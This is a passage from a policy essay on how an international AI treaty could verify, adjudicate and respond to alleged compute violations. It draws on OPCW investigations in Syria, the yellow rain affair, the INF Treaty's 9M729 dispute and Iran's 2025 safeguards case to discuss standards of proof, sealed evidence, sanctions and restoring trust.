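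The answers can differ. According to the same report, staging an attack with a real chemical weapon would still count as using one. The same would apply to prohibited training that an intruder ran on an innocent host's chips. The OPCW also distinguishes a state that uses the weapons from one that fails to investigate or punish their use. An AI treaty would need that distinction for a government that didn't order a company's secret training run but did nothing to stop it.

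Even specialists treat these questions as one. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) described the team's first report as a formal charge that Syria had violated the convention, although the team had no authority to rule on compliance. The convention itself is vague about who determines a breach, according to Trapp's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019). Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the executive council to decide.

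### How sure they have to be

The OPCW's investigators use the standard "reasonable grounds to believe", which they define as a sufficient and reliable body of information. Lawyers usually consider this less demanding than the standards courts apply. The probabilities below are rough because only the balance of probabilities has an accepted numerical value.

| Standard | Meaning | Rough probability |
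|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable information supports the conclusion | No agreed figure |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly likely | Perhaps 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative remains | Perhaps 95% |

In the earlier example, an alarm supported by unusual network traffic had a 57 percent chance of being a real violation. That would meet the balance of probabilities standard but not the clear and convincing evidence standard. If the re-run sample had also failed to match, the chance would have been 96 percent, which meets every standard in the table.

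The right standard depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. If *W* is the harm from condemning an innocent state and *M* the harm from clearing a guilty one, the council should find against a state when:

chance of a violation > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If condemning an innocent party and clearing a guilty one are equally bad, the threshold for finding a violation is a 50 percent probability of guilt. It rises to 75 percent if condemning the innocent is three times as bad, and falls to 20 percent if clearing the guilty is four times as bad. Rivals will disagree about these harms as much as about the evidence, especially when one of them is accused, which is another reason to set the standard before a case arises.

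The wording of a finding also matters. The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020) argued that the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the investigators had failed to reach an unequivocal conclusion. An earlier joint team from the OPCW and the UN had written that it "is confident" that Syria released sarin at Khan Shaykhun, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. Russia rejected that finding too, so stronger wording alone wouldn't have persuaded it. But a treaty that defined its standard of proof in advance would at least make it harder to present a term of art as an admission of doubt.

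### Arguing from a secret computation

A compliance verdict gives investigators little evidence with which to persuade outsiders. Outsiders can check the verdict's signature but can't repeat the measurement, and even an innocent host may prefer to keep its workload secret. Most governments would therefore have to choose which experts to believe, and many would believe their allies' experts.

Better cryptography doesn't remove this difficulty. Daley points out that a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what a proof reveals, but the parties must still agree on whom to trust to judge ambiguous evidence.

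The secretariat could make its case easier to follow by publishing the rule file, the time-stamped hashes of the logs and the answers to the agreed yes-or-no questions. It could also run an invented workload on an identical chip in front of all the members to show them that the processor counts correctly. This would support the method but would not prove that the disputed chip worked properly on the day in question.

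### Syria and the Douma report

The OPCW created its attribution team after a deadlock in the UN Security Council. When the joint OPCW-UN team began blaming Syrian forces for chemical attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint team's mandate. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify those responsible. Trapp reports that some members considered this a disguised amendment of the convention.

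By then the OPCW was already investigating the chlorine attack on Douma of 7 April 2018. Its fact-finding mission reached the sites two weeks after the attack, and Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* notes that the mission saw evidence of tampering there. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It thought two gas cylinders found at the sites were a possible source.

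McLeish, in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*, describes the reaction. Iran criticised the mission's methods and the delay of almost a year. Russia argued that the condition of the cylinders didn't fit a drop from an aircraft. Then someone leaked an internal assessment by an OPCW staff member, who thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand. The director-general said the assessment strayed into attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate, and had its author pass it to the new attribution team.

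That was a defensible reading of the mandate, but it left a serious technical disagreement out of the published report, and the leak made it look like a cover-up, which critics exploited. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, a partisan attack on the investigation, complains that the executive council voted down a proposal for every member of the mission to brief governments. Publishing the dissent with a reply would probably have done less damage.

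The attribution team took up the alternative explanation nearly four years later. Oñate (2023), in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, explains that the team, which Oñate led, treated a staged attack as one of four scenarios and looked for evidence that would separate them:

- Chemical traces in 70 samples showed a spread of chlorine that would have been extremely difficult to imitate at two sites. The stagers would also have had to guess which samples inspectors would take.
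- Two independent models of how the gas spread matched the witnesses' accounts of how quickly people fell ill.
- Munitions and ballistics experts found the damage to both cylinders inconsistent with placement by hand.
- Flight data showed at least five helicopters of the right type over the city at the time.

The team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Its conclusion is much more persuasive than the 2019 report's because the team tested Syria's explanation against several independent kinds of evidence.

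The OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the attribution team never got into the sites because Syria refused access. Syria said that an Israeli airstrike had destroyed the two cylinders in June 2021, and Al-Bab (2021), a website on Middle Eastern politics, reported that Syria ignored repeated requests for proof. The team drew no inference from Syria's silence. This made the finding harder to attack, but it also meant that Syria's refusal to cooperate did not count as evidence against it.

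Russia had already used such gaps against the team's first report, on attacks at Ltamenah in 2017. It objected that investigators had worked remotely, cited unnamed specialists and institutes more than 50 times, and received samples months after the attacks from groups hostile to the Syrian government. It also pointed to inconsistencies, such as one OPCW report mentioning two helicopters and the next only one. The complaint about remote work was weak, since Syria had refused to let the team in. The complaints about custody and anonymous experts are harder to dismiss, because outsiders couldn't check either.

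The council nevertheless acted on the Ltamenah report in July 2020, by 29 votes to three with nine abstentions. A decision needs two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, U.S. Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people sick, and an American laboratory had found high levels of the toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A U.S. report the next year counted more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

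The physical evidence soon weakened. The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues proposed that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate in swarms. British and U.S. Army laboratories tested dozens of other samples without confirming the toxins. UN experts, who couldn't enter Laos or Cambodia, reported in 1982 that they couldn't prove the allegations but couldn't disregard the circumstantial evidence. The United States never withdrew the accusation, and a few researchers still think that some kind of chemical attack took place.

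The accusation was easy to reject because Washington made it publicly before other laboratories had repeated the result. Nobody had a reliable record of how the samples got from the alleged attacks to the laboratory. The accusers also knew too little about the yellow spots and fungal toxins found where no attack had occurred. An AI treaty's secretariat could make the same mistake with an odd pattern in a chip's log. It would need comparable logs from innocent sites and a second laboratory's result before anyone made an accusation that would be embarrassing to withdraw.

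### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, but to protect its sources it didn't publicly name the missile for more than three years. After the United States identified it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was 480 kilometres. In late 2018 American officials said Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then at shorter distances from a mobile one, to disguise what the missile could do.

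In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube and launcher near Moscow and invited foreign officials. The United States and its NATO allies stayed away. Under the treaty, a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly until it ran out of fuel, which nobody can determine by looking at a launch tube. Russia in turn rejected American assurances about missile defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty that August. Later that month it tested a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, which Russia took as proof that it had been right.

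Each government chose its own evidence, and none of it settled the disputed point. The treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001, and its commission consisted only of the parties, so no neutral body could propose a better test. American allies came to support the accusation, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation independently. This helped unite NATO but didn't convince Russia or save the treaty.

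A data center tour could be equally irrelevant. If the parties dispute how many operations a run used, visitors can't determine that by looking at the host's racks.

### Iran in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The agency's inspectors had found processed uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and concluded after years of questions that Iran had no technically credible explanation. Iran had suggested, without giving evidence, that saboteurs might have planted some of the uranium.

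The technical case was strong because the agency had collected the samples itself and had given Iran years to respond. But the case mostly concerned material and activities from decades earlier. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack and suspended cooperation in July. In September UN sanctions returned under a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, though Russia and China said this was not legally valid.

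Israel had probably planned its attack long before the vote, so the finding may not have caused it. The case still shows how easily people can read too much into a narrow finding. If an AI treaty's council found that a state had failed to explain 500 silent chips, some governments would take that to mean the state was building superintelligence. The MIRI draft's presumption about unauthorised development would encourage that reading. A finding should therefore state which violations the evidence doesn't establish.

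### Rival experts and the same sealed data

In the disputes over Douma and the 9M729 missile, the two sides argued from different evidence. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving experts from both blocs identical copies of the sealed logs, records and chip images in a jointly guarded room. If the experts still disagreed, they would have to identify the step where their analyses diverged.

Experts appointed by governments may reach the conclusion their government wants. The secretariat could test them by hiding the disputed case among others with known answers. The OPCW already has its laboratories pass regular proficiency tests, and sends control samples along with the real ones under new codes. The secretariat could prepare ten sets of logs, with the disputed set placed among nine from staged violations and innocent runs. An expert who cleared several known violations would lose credibility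 on the disputed set. The host's own experts might recognise their site's work, so the secretariat would have to remove identifying details first. Some details may be impossible to remove without spoiling the evidence.

Joint laboratories would help most if they started before any dispute. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI is changing too fast for a process that long, so Daley proposes short, repeated cycles that could begin unofficially. Shih and colleagues also discuss how China and the United States could develop verification methods that both trust. For sensitive cases, Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel that keeps its methods confidential but releases its conclusions and the range of uncertainty.

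The panel should publish the majority's view and any dissent in one document, with the reasons for both. A government could abuse this by ordering its experts to dissent every time, but a dissent with no technical argument would be easy to recognise. The Douma dissent, by contrast, raised a specific question about the cylinders that deserved an answer in 2019.

### A test that binds both sides

The parties could also agree on what each possible result will mean before anyone sees it. Suppose innocent faults cause mismatches in 0.1 percent of records, and the parties re-run 300 of a host's records, chosen at random. They could agree that zero mismatches will clear the host, one or two will be inconclusive, and three or more will count as proof of false records.

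| Host | Cleared | Inconclusive | Found to have false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, 0.1% of records mismatch | 74% | 26% | 0.4% |
| Violator, 1% of records false | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Violator, 3% of records false | 0.01% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

If the result is inconclusive, the check could be repeated once with 300 new records. The two rounds together would clear 93 percent of innocent hosts and find against 79 percent of violators that falsified 1 percent of their records. About 7 percent of the innocent hosts and 14 percent of those violators would remain unresolved.

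The treaty needs a rule for inconclusive results, or each side will claim that they prove it right. The OPCW (2024) closed its investigations of two alleged attacks from 2017 by stating that its information, which included contradictory reports and inaccuracies, was insufficient to establish that anyone had used chemicals as a weapon. This wording neither accuses nor clears anyone. An AI treaty could also require the secretariat to keep the evidence sealed, the host to accept closer monitoring for a fixed period, and either side to present new evidence before reopening the case. Without a time limit on the closer monitoring, an accuser could impose it indefinitely by raising doubts it can't prove.

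The parties could agree on a test that measures the wrong thing. Checking the 300 records, for example, can't reveal work that the host never recorded. The parties would have to argue about that limitation while writing the rule, before either knew which side it would favour.

### Should the finding be automatic?

A treaty could go further and make the test result the finding, without a vote. This would be fast, which matters when a large site can finish a prohibited run in hours. It would also treat a great power like any other member and spare smaller governments from publicly condemning an ally or trading partner.

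If an automatic rule acted on alarms alone, 92 percent of its findings would be wrong, given 20 false alarms and 1.8 real ones a year. If each alarm first led to the two-round test above, and violators falsified 1 percent of their records, the rule would produce about 1.4 correct findings a year and one wrong finding every 11 years.

That error rate holds only if faults are independent. If a bad software update raised an innocent host's mismatch rate to 1 percent, the test couldn't distinguish it from a violator, and the result would be a finding against the host 79 percent of the time. A human panel might notice that every site with the update had the same problem. An automatic rule would account for this only if its drafters had anticipated it. A council also needs discretion when a technical breach is trivial, or when a host reported its own mistake.

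Automation is easiest to justify for the question of fact. A test could automatically establish that records don't match, and the treaty could let that result stand unless the panel identified an error within a few days. People would still have to decide who was responsible and whether the treaty was broken, because those questions require weighing evidence that no formula covers.

### Intelligence that nobody else may see

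Intelligence agencies may have the only evidence of a secret data center or of an order to cheat. Excluding that evidence would keep the council from considering what its most capable members already know. But the accused can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, and other governments can't tell a reliable source from a mistaken or invented one.

How much a claim based on secret evidence proves depends on how far the listener trusts the accuser. Suppose a violation initially seems 25 percent likely, and everyone expects the accuser to make its claim in 90 percent of real cases. An ally who thinks the accuser would make the same claim about an innocent state only 5 percent of the time would raise the chance of a violation to 86 percent. A rival who reasons just as correctly but puts that 5 percent figure at 60 percent would reach only 33 percent.

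Intelligence is more useful as a lead than as proof. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear site. The International Atomic Energy Agency took its own samples there the next year and found uranium particles, which became part of the case against Iran. Governments no longer had to trust Israel on that point. An AI treaty could likewise let secret intelligence start an inquiry but not be the sole basis for a finding. This rule would fail when a host blocked the inspection that could confirm the lead, unless the treaty made refusal itself a violation.

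A panel of cleared experts could examine the intelligence and report only how reliable it seemed. Intelligence agencies would probably show the panel less than they show allies, particularly if it included experts from the accused state. Without those experts, the accused state would have little reason to accept the panel's opinion.

### Two vetoes and a divided verdict

The consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the United States or China block an inspection. It would also let either country veto a finding against itself.

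In the Syrian case, members could get around the Security Council veto by voting in a different organisation, but the result still depended on the voting rule. Creating an attribution team required two thirds of those voting for or against, and it passed with 82 of 106 votes, or 77 percent. If the rule had required two thirds of the 152 states attending, those 82 votes would have been only 54 percent, and the team would not have been created.

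A council of two has no larger body to which it can refer a dispute, and the two powers might not join a treaty that created one. A more realistic change is to stop the council from deciding the facts. The secretariat would publish what it had established, and the result of an agreed test would stand unless both powers rejected it. The accused could still veto a formal finding of breach, but the facts would already be public. A chair from a third state could break ties on the expert panel, if both powers had approved that person before the dispute.

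Even so, one bloc may accept a finding while the other rejects it. The finding still gives undecided governments something better than the accuser's word, and it preserves evidence in a form that others can use later. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts six attacks that the OPCW's team attributed to Bashar al-Assad's forces across five reports. One of those reports blamed Islamic State instead, which makes it harder to argue that the team was only looking for evidence against Syria's government. Russia rejected the findings against Assad, but they remained on record after he fell in December 2024.

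Syria's new government gave investigators "full and unfettered access", according to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*. In January, the OPCW (2026) attributed the October 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita to the Syrian air force. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that inspectors have since found a significant cache of undeclared chemical weapons and documents. Syria has also regained its vote in the OPCW, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

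That confirmation came years after the attacks and depended on a change of government. States deciding whether to stay in an AI treaty would have months at most. If only one bloc believed the finding, the other would be convinced that its rival had cheated or made a false accusation.

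## Responding to the finding and restoring confidence

Whatever the finding, the parties need an agreed response. They also need a condition for ending that response, because a state that expects indefinite punishment has little reason to cooperate.

| Finding | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Return the chips to service and compensate the host | The chips pass their tests and report normally |
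| Inconclusive | Closer monitoring, with the evidence kept under seal | A fixed date, unless new evidence appears |
| Minor or technical breach | A repair plan with a deadline and progress reports | The secretariat confirms the repair |
| Serious breach | Suspect chips stay off; surrender of hardware; sanctions | Inspectors confirm the surrender and the state declares any other hidden sites |
| Refusal to cooperate | Suspect chips stay off; loss of voting rights; sanctions | Inspectors get the access they asked for |

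The last row assumes that the treaty makes refusal a violation in itself.

### From repair plans to sanctions

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council first asks a state to correct the problem by a set date. Trapp explains that if the state fails to do so, the full membership can restrict that state's rights. For more serious violations, the members can recommend collective measures or take the case to the UN. They can't authorise force, which is up to the UN Security Council.

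Article XI(3) of the draft by Scher and colleagues lists four responses to a violation. The council can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include military strikes. The article doesn't link these responses to particular kinds of breach or levels of proof.

Under the consensus rule, either the United States or China could veto even extra monitoring of itself, although Article XII would still let the other use force. The drafters could narrow this gap by letting the technical secretariat impose the mildest measures, with no veto for either country.

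A state might also leave the agreement to escape a penalty. The draft requires a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other states could still use force against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and note that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

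### Matching the response to certainty and severity

A response should depend on how likely it is that the breach happened and how much harm it could do. The percentages below are illustrative and follow the standards of proof described earlier.

| Chance of a breach | Minor breach | Serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Technical questions | Closer monitoring; a short, renewable shutdown of suspect chips |
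| 50–75% | Voluntary repair plan | Suspect chips sealed and switched off; more inspections |
| 75–95% | Required repair plan | The same, plus sanctions that expire unless the council renews them |
| Above 95% | Required repair plan; stricter monitoring for repeat offenders | Surrender or destruction of hardware; longer sanctions; force only if nothing milder can stop the danger |

A late report wouldn't justify confiscating a data center, even if the violation were certain. Strong suspicion of a very dangerous training run would justify switching the chips off, but not destroying them.

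Reversible measures limit the cost of a mistake. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the example site's 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. Switching them off for 30 days would cost about $197 million at the rental price used earlier. If the chance of a violation were 57 percent, there would be a 43 percent chance that the host was innocent. The expected loss from wrongly destroying the chips would then be about $1.3 billion, compared with $85 million for wrongly shutting them down. The host could also restart the chips after a shutdown if new evidence cleared it.

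*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals, four of which include kill switches, but permanently disabling a chip is as irreversible as destroying it. An operating licence that the parties can renew is safer, although Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that built the other's guarantee processors might exploit deliberate flaws in the licence system to restrict the other's chips. Even a reversible measure can do lasting harm if it continues for months, so each measure should expire unless the council finds new reasons to renew it.

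### Sabotage and military strikes under Article XII

Article XII applies when there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence in violation of its rules or is about to. Protective Actions can include cyberattacks on AI development, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues attach several conditions:

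- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first.
- The acting state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
- It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government.
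- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited activity has ended, or once the dangerous hardware has been verifiably surrendered or destroyed.
- The executive council reviews the action and can apply the Article XI measures if it was unjustified.

The other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that similar agreements often leave this threat unstated. They think stating it openly would deter violators more effectively, including leaders who wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. It also lets the treaty limit the use of force and require a review. These advantages matter because other governments could judge an attack by rules the attacker had accepted.

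The draft doesn't specify how strong "credible evidence" must be. Because it assumes the worst case for unauthorised training above its limits, a false report of a large training run could seem to justify an attack.

A government that greatly fears superintelligence might act on very weak evidence. Suppose it thinks missing a real attempt would be 99 times as bad as attacking an innocent state. Under the formula for weighing the two mistakes, it should act whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 percent. Each alarm in the earlier example had an 8 percent chance of being real before any investigation, so this government would attack after every alarm and hit an innocent state about 20 times a year.

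That reasoning compares an attack only with doing nothing. At a declared site, cutting the power would stop a training run with far less risk of war, so an attack would add little. An attack might add more if the host refused to switch the chips off or if the site was secret. But evidence of a secret site would probably come from intelligence that other governments couldn't check.

The treaty could state that a chip's verdict is never credible evidence by itself. It could also require that the host be offered a final chance to shut down the site, with observers watching, before anyone attacks. A guilty host could use that time to send its model elsewhere, so the offer might last only a few hours.

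The council's review would be a weak safeguard because it would probably come after the damage, and the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. An innocent nuclear power might retaliate despite its promise not to. Cyberattacks could also stop chips from reporting, which other states might mistake for a violation.

### How the chemical weapons body handled missed deadlines

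Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their stockpiles by April 2007, or by 29 April 2012 with the longest possible extension. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed about 90 percent of its roughly 28,000 tons and Russia 60 percent of its 40,000, according to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). Libya had also fallen behind after equipment broke down and civil war began.

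The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) sets out a response that the members agreed on five months before the deadline. If any of the three states missed the deadline, it would have to submit a detailed plan with a completion date. It would also report on its progress and brief the council in a closed meeting at each regular session. The head of the secretariat would report separately, using inspectors' findings, and council delegations would visit the destruction sites. The members would review progress every year.

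The decision contained no accusation of a violation. Trapp notes that the word "compliance" appears in it only twice, both times in the preamble. Members rejected using the treaty's sanctions article as politically unwise, and changing the deadline would have made the delay seem normal. *The OPCW's Arrangements* compares the result to procedures in environmental treaties, which are meant to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a state can start the procedure itself by reporting that it expects to fall short.

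Some critics thought the response was too soft. Iran wanted the decision to recognise the delays as noncompliance and report them to the UN. Koplow, in *Train Wreck*, called the American failure "a blatant transgression" of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. But Russia and the United States did both finish the work. Russia had planned to finish by December 2015 but took until September 2017, while the United States finished in July 2023, two months ahead of its plan.

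An AI treaty could handle late register updates, overdue firmware or badly kept repair records in the same way. But it would need to reproduce two advantages of the chemical arrangement: the states had admitted the problem beforehand, and inspectors could verify how much of the declared stockpiles remained. A lenient procedure should therefore apply only if the operator reports the problem promptly and inspectors can account for the chips.

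The repair deadline should depend on how many chips the problem affects. A hundred chips would take months to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the operator could have 30 days to update the chips' firmware. Ten thousand chips could reach it in three days, so the operator should switch them off until the update is complete. Small states should get the same leniency as large ones, or they will conclude that the informal procedure exists to protect the great powers.

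### Returning cleared chips to service

A cleared host may still have chips that nobody can trust. If a chip's enclosure is intact and its key is safe, the secretariat can check its firmware and let it restart. If the chip has lost its key, or someone may have copied it, the guarantee processor has to generate a new one inside the enclosure. Witnesses from both sides then record the matching public key in the register, and the secretariat cancels the old key so that nobody can sign reports with a copy.

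Chips with a damaged enclosure or an altered processor need to be repaired and inspected again, or replaced, because a new key doesn't fix either problem. Before any chip returns to normal work, the secretariat should test it with examples of both permitted and prohibited work to make sure it reports each correctly.

Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft don't provide for compensation. The fund proposed earlier would pay for lost computing time, and it should also pay to replace chips that specialists destroyed. Replacing 57 H100s would cost about $1.8 million at the 2025 price. Exposed trade secrets would be harder to price. A state that attacks a compliant site should pay for all the damage, so that other hosts don't share the cost of its mistake.

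The secretariat also has to correct whatever caused the alarm. If it was firmware, the secretariat should recheck the verdicts of every site that used the same version, including the clean verdicts, because the same fault might have hidden a violation elsewhere. It shouldn't change the alarm threshold after a single false alarm, since the parties expected some when they set it. If they expected 20 a year, 30 or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time and would justify a review.

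A correction should reach everyone who heard the accusation. After the Kara Sea alarm in August 1997, the CIA took until November to conclude that the event was not nuclear. A treaty could require a public correction within 30 days of a finding that clears a state. The secretariat could wait until every site had installed the fix before releasing technical details that would help saboteurs repeat the error.

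### Rebuilding trust after a real breach

Syria's case shows how long recovery from a serious breach can take. In April 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the executive council and hold office, the Oman Observer reported. No member had faced this penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension was to last until Syria completed all the measures the council had demanded in 2020, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025).

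The council restored those rights on 9 July 2026, before Syria had destroyed all its remaining chemical weapons. Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 67 states sponsored the decision. According to DW, the decision cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. The council said it would keep monitoring Syria's progress, L'Orient Today reported. An AI treaty could likewise restore a state's vote to reward its cooperation, while keeping the extra inspections until the state finishes the remaining work.

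Discovering one hidden site also raises the question of how many others exist. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons locations when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW later suspected about 100 more. How much a discovery should increase suspicion depends on how well inspectors search. Suppose a violator is equally likely to have one hidden data center or four, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding each. If they find exactly one, the chance that there are three more is 58 percent. If they had an 80 percent chance of finding each site, the chance of three more would be only 3 percent.

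Small data centers would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* says satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Purchase records would help but also have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners.

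After a serious breach, the state could open its chip purchase records, make more staff available for interviews and accept extra inspections throughout its territory. It could also get a short period to declare any other hidden sites in return for a lighter penalty. The parties need to agree when the extra measures will end. In the example with a 30 percent chance of finding each site, three further searches that found nothing would lower the chance of more hidden sites from 58 percent to about 5 percent, as long as the searches didn't all have the same blind spots.

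### Penalties for dishonest accusations

An accuser that knowingly presents false evidence, or conceals evidence that would clear the host, should compensate the host for its losses and temporarily lose its right to request inspections. An accuser that made an honest mistake should not be penalized. The council should apply the same standard of proof to a finding of dishonesty as to any other breach.

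Staging a frame-up should count as a serious breach, because it attacks the monitoring system and could start a war. The council could impose sanctions on the responsible state, or require it to accept extra inspections or give up some of its own chips. Because saboteurs are hard to identify, the penalty has to be much larger than what they could expect to gain. The parties should also be able to reopen a case years later, since finding the culprit may take as long as it did after Olympic Destroyer.

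The United States or China could veto these penalties too, but the secretariat should still be able to clear the accused state publicly. If a company or an insider staged the alarm without government help, the saboteur's government should have to investigate and prosecute, and failing to do so would itself be a breach.
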